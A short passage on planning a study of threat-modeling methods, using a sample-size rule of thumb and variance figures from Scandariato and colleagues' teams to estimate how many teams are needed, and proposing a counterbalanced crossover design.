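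The study would need a lot of teams because their results vary so much. A common rule of thumb for the number of teams in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ d)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between teams and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. Among Scandariato and colleagues' first ten teams, σ was 13.8 threats. Detecting a difference of ten threats would therefore take about 30 teams in each group, and a difference of five would take about 120. Researchers could manage with fewer if each team analysed two similar systems, one with a combined model and one with separate models. Half the teams would start with the combined model, so that practice didn't favour either method.
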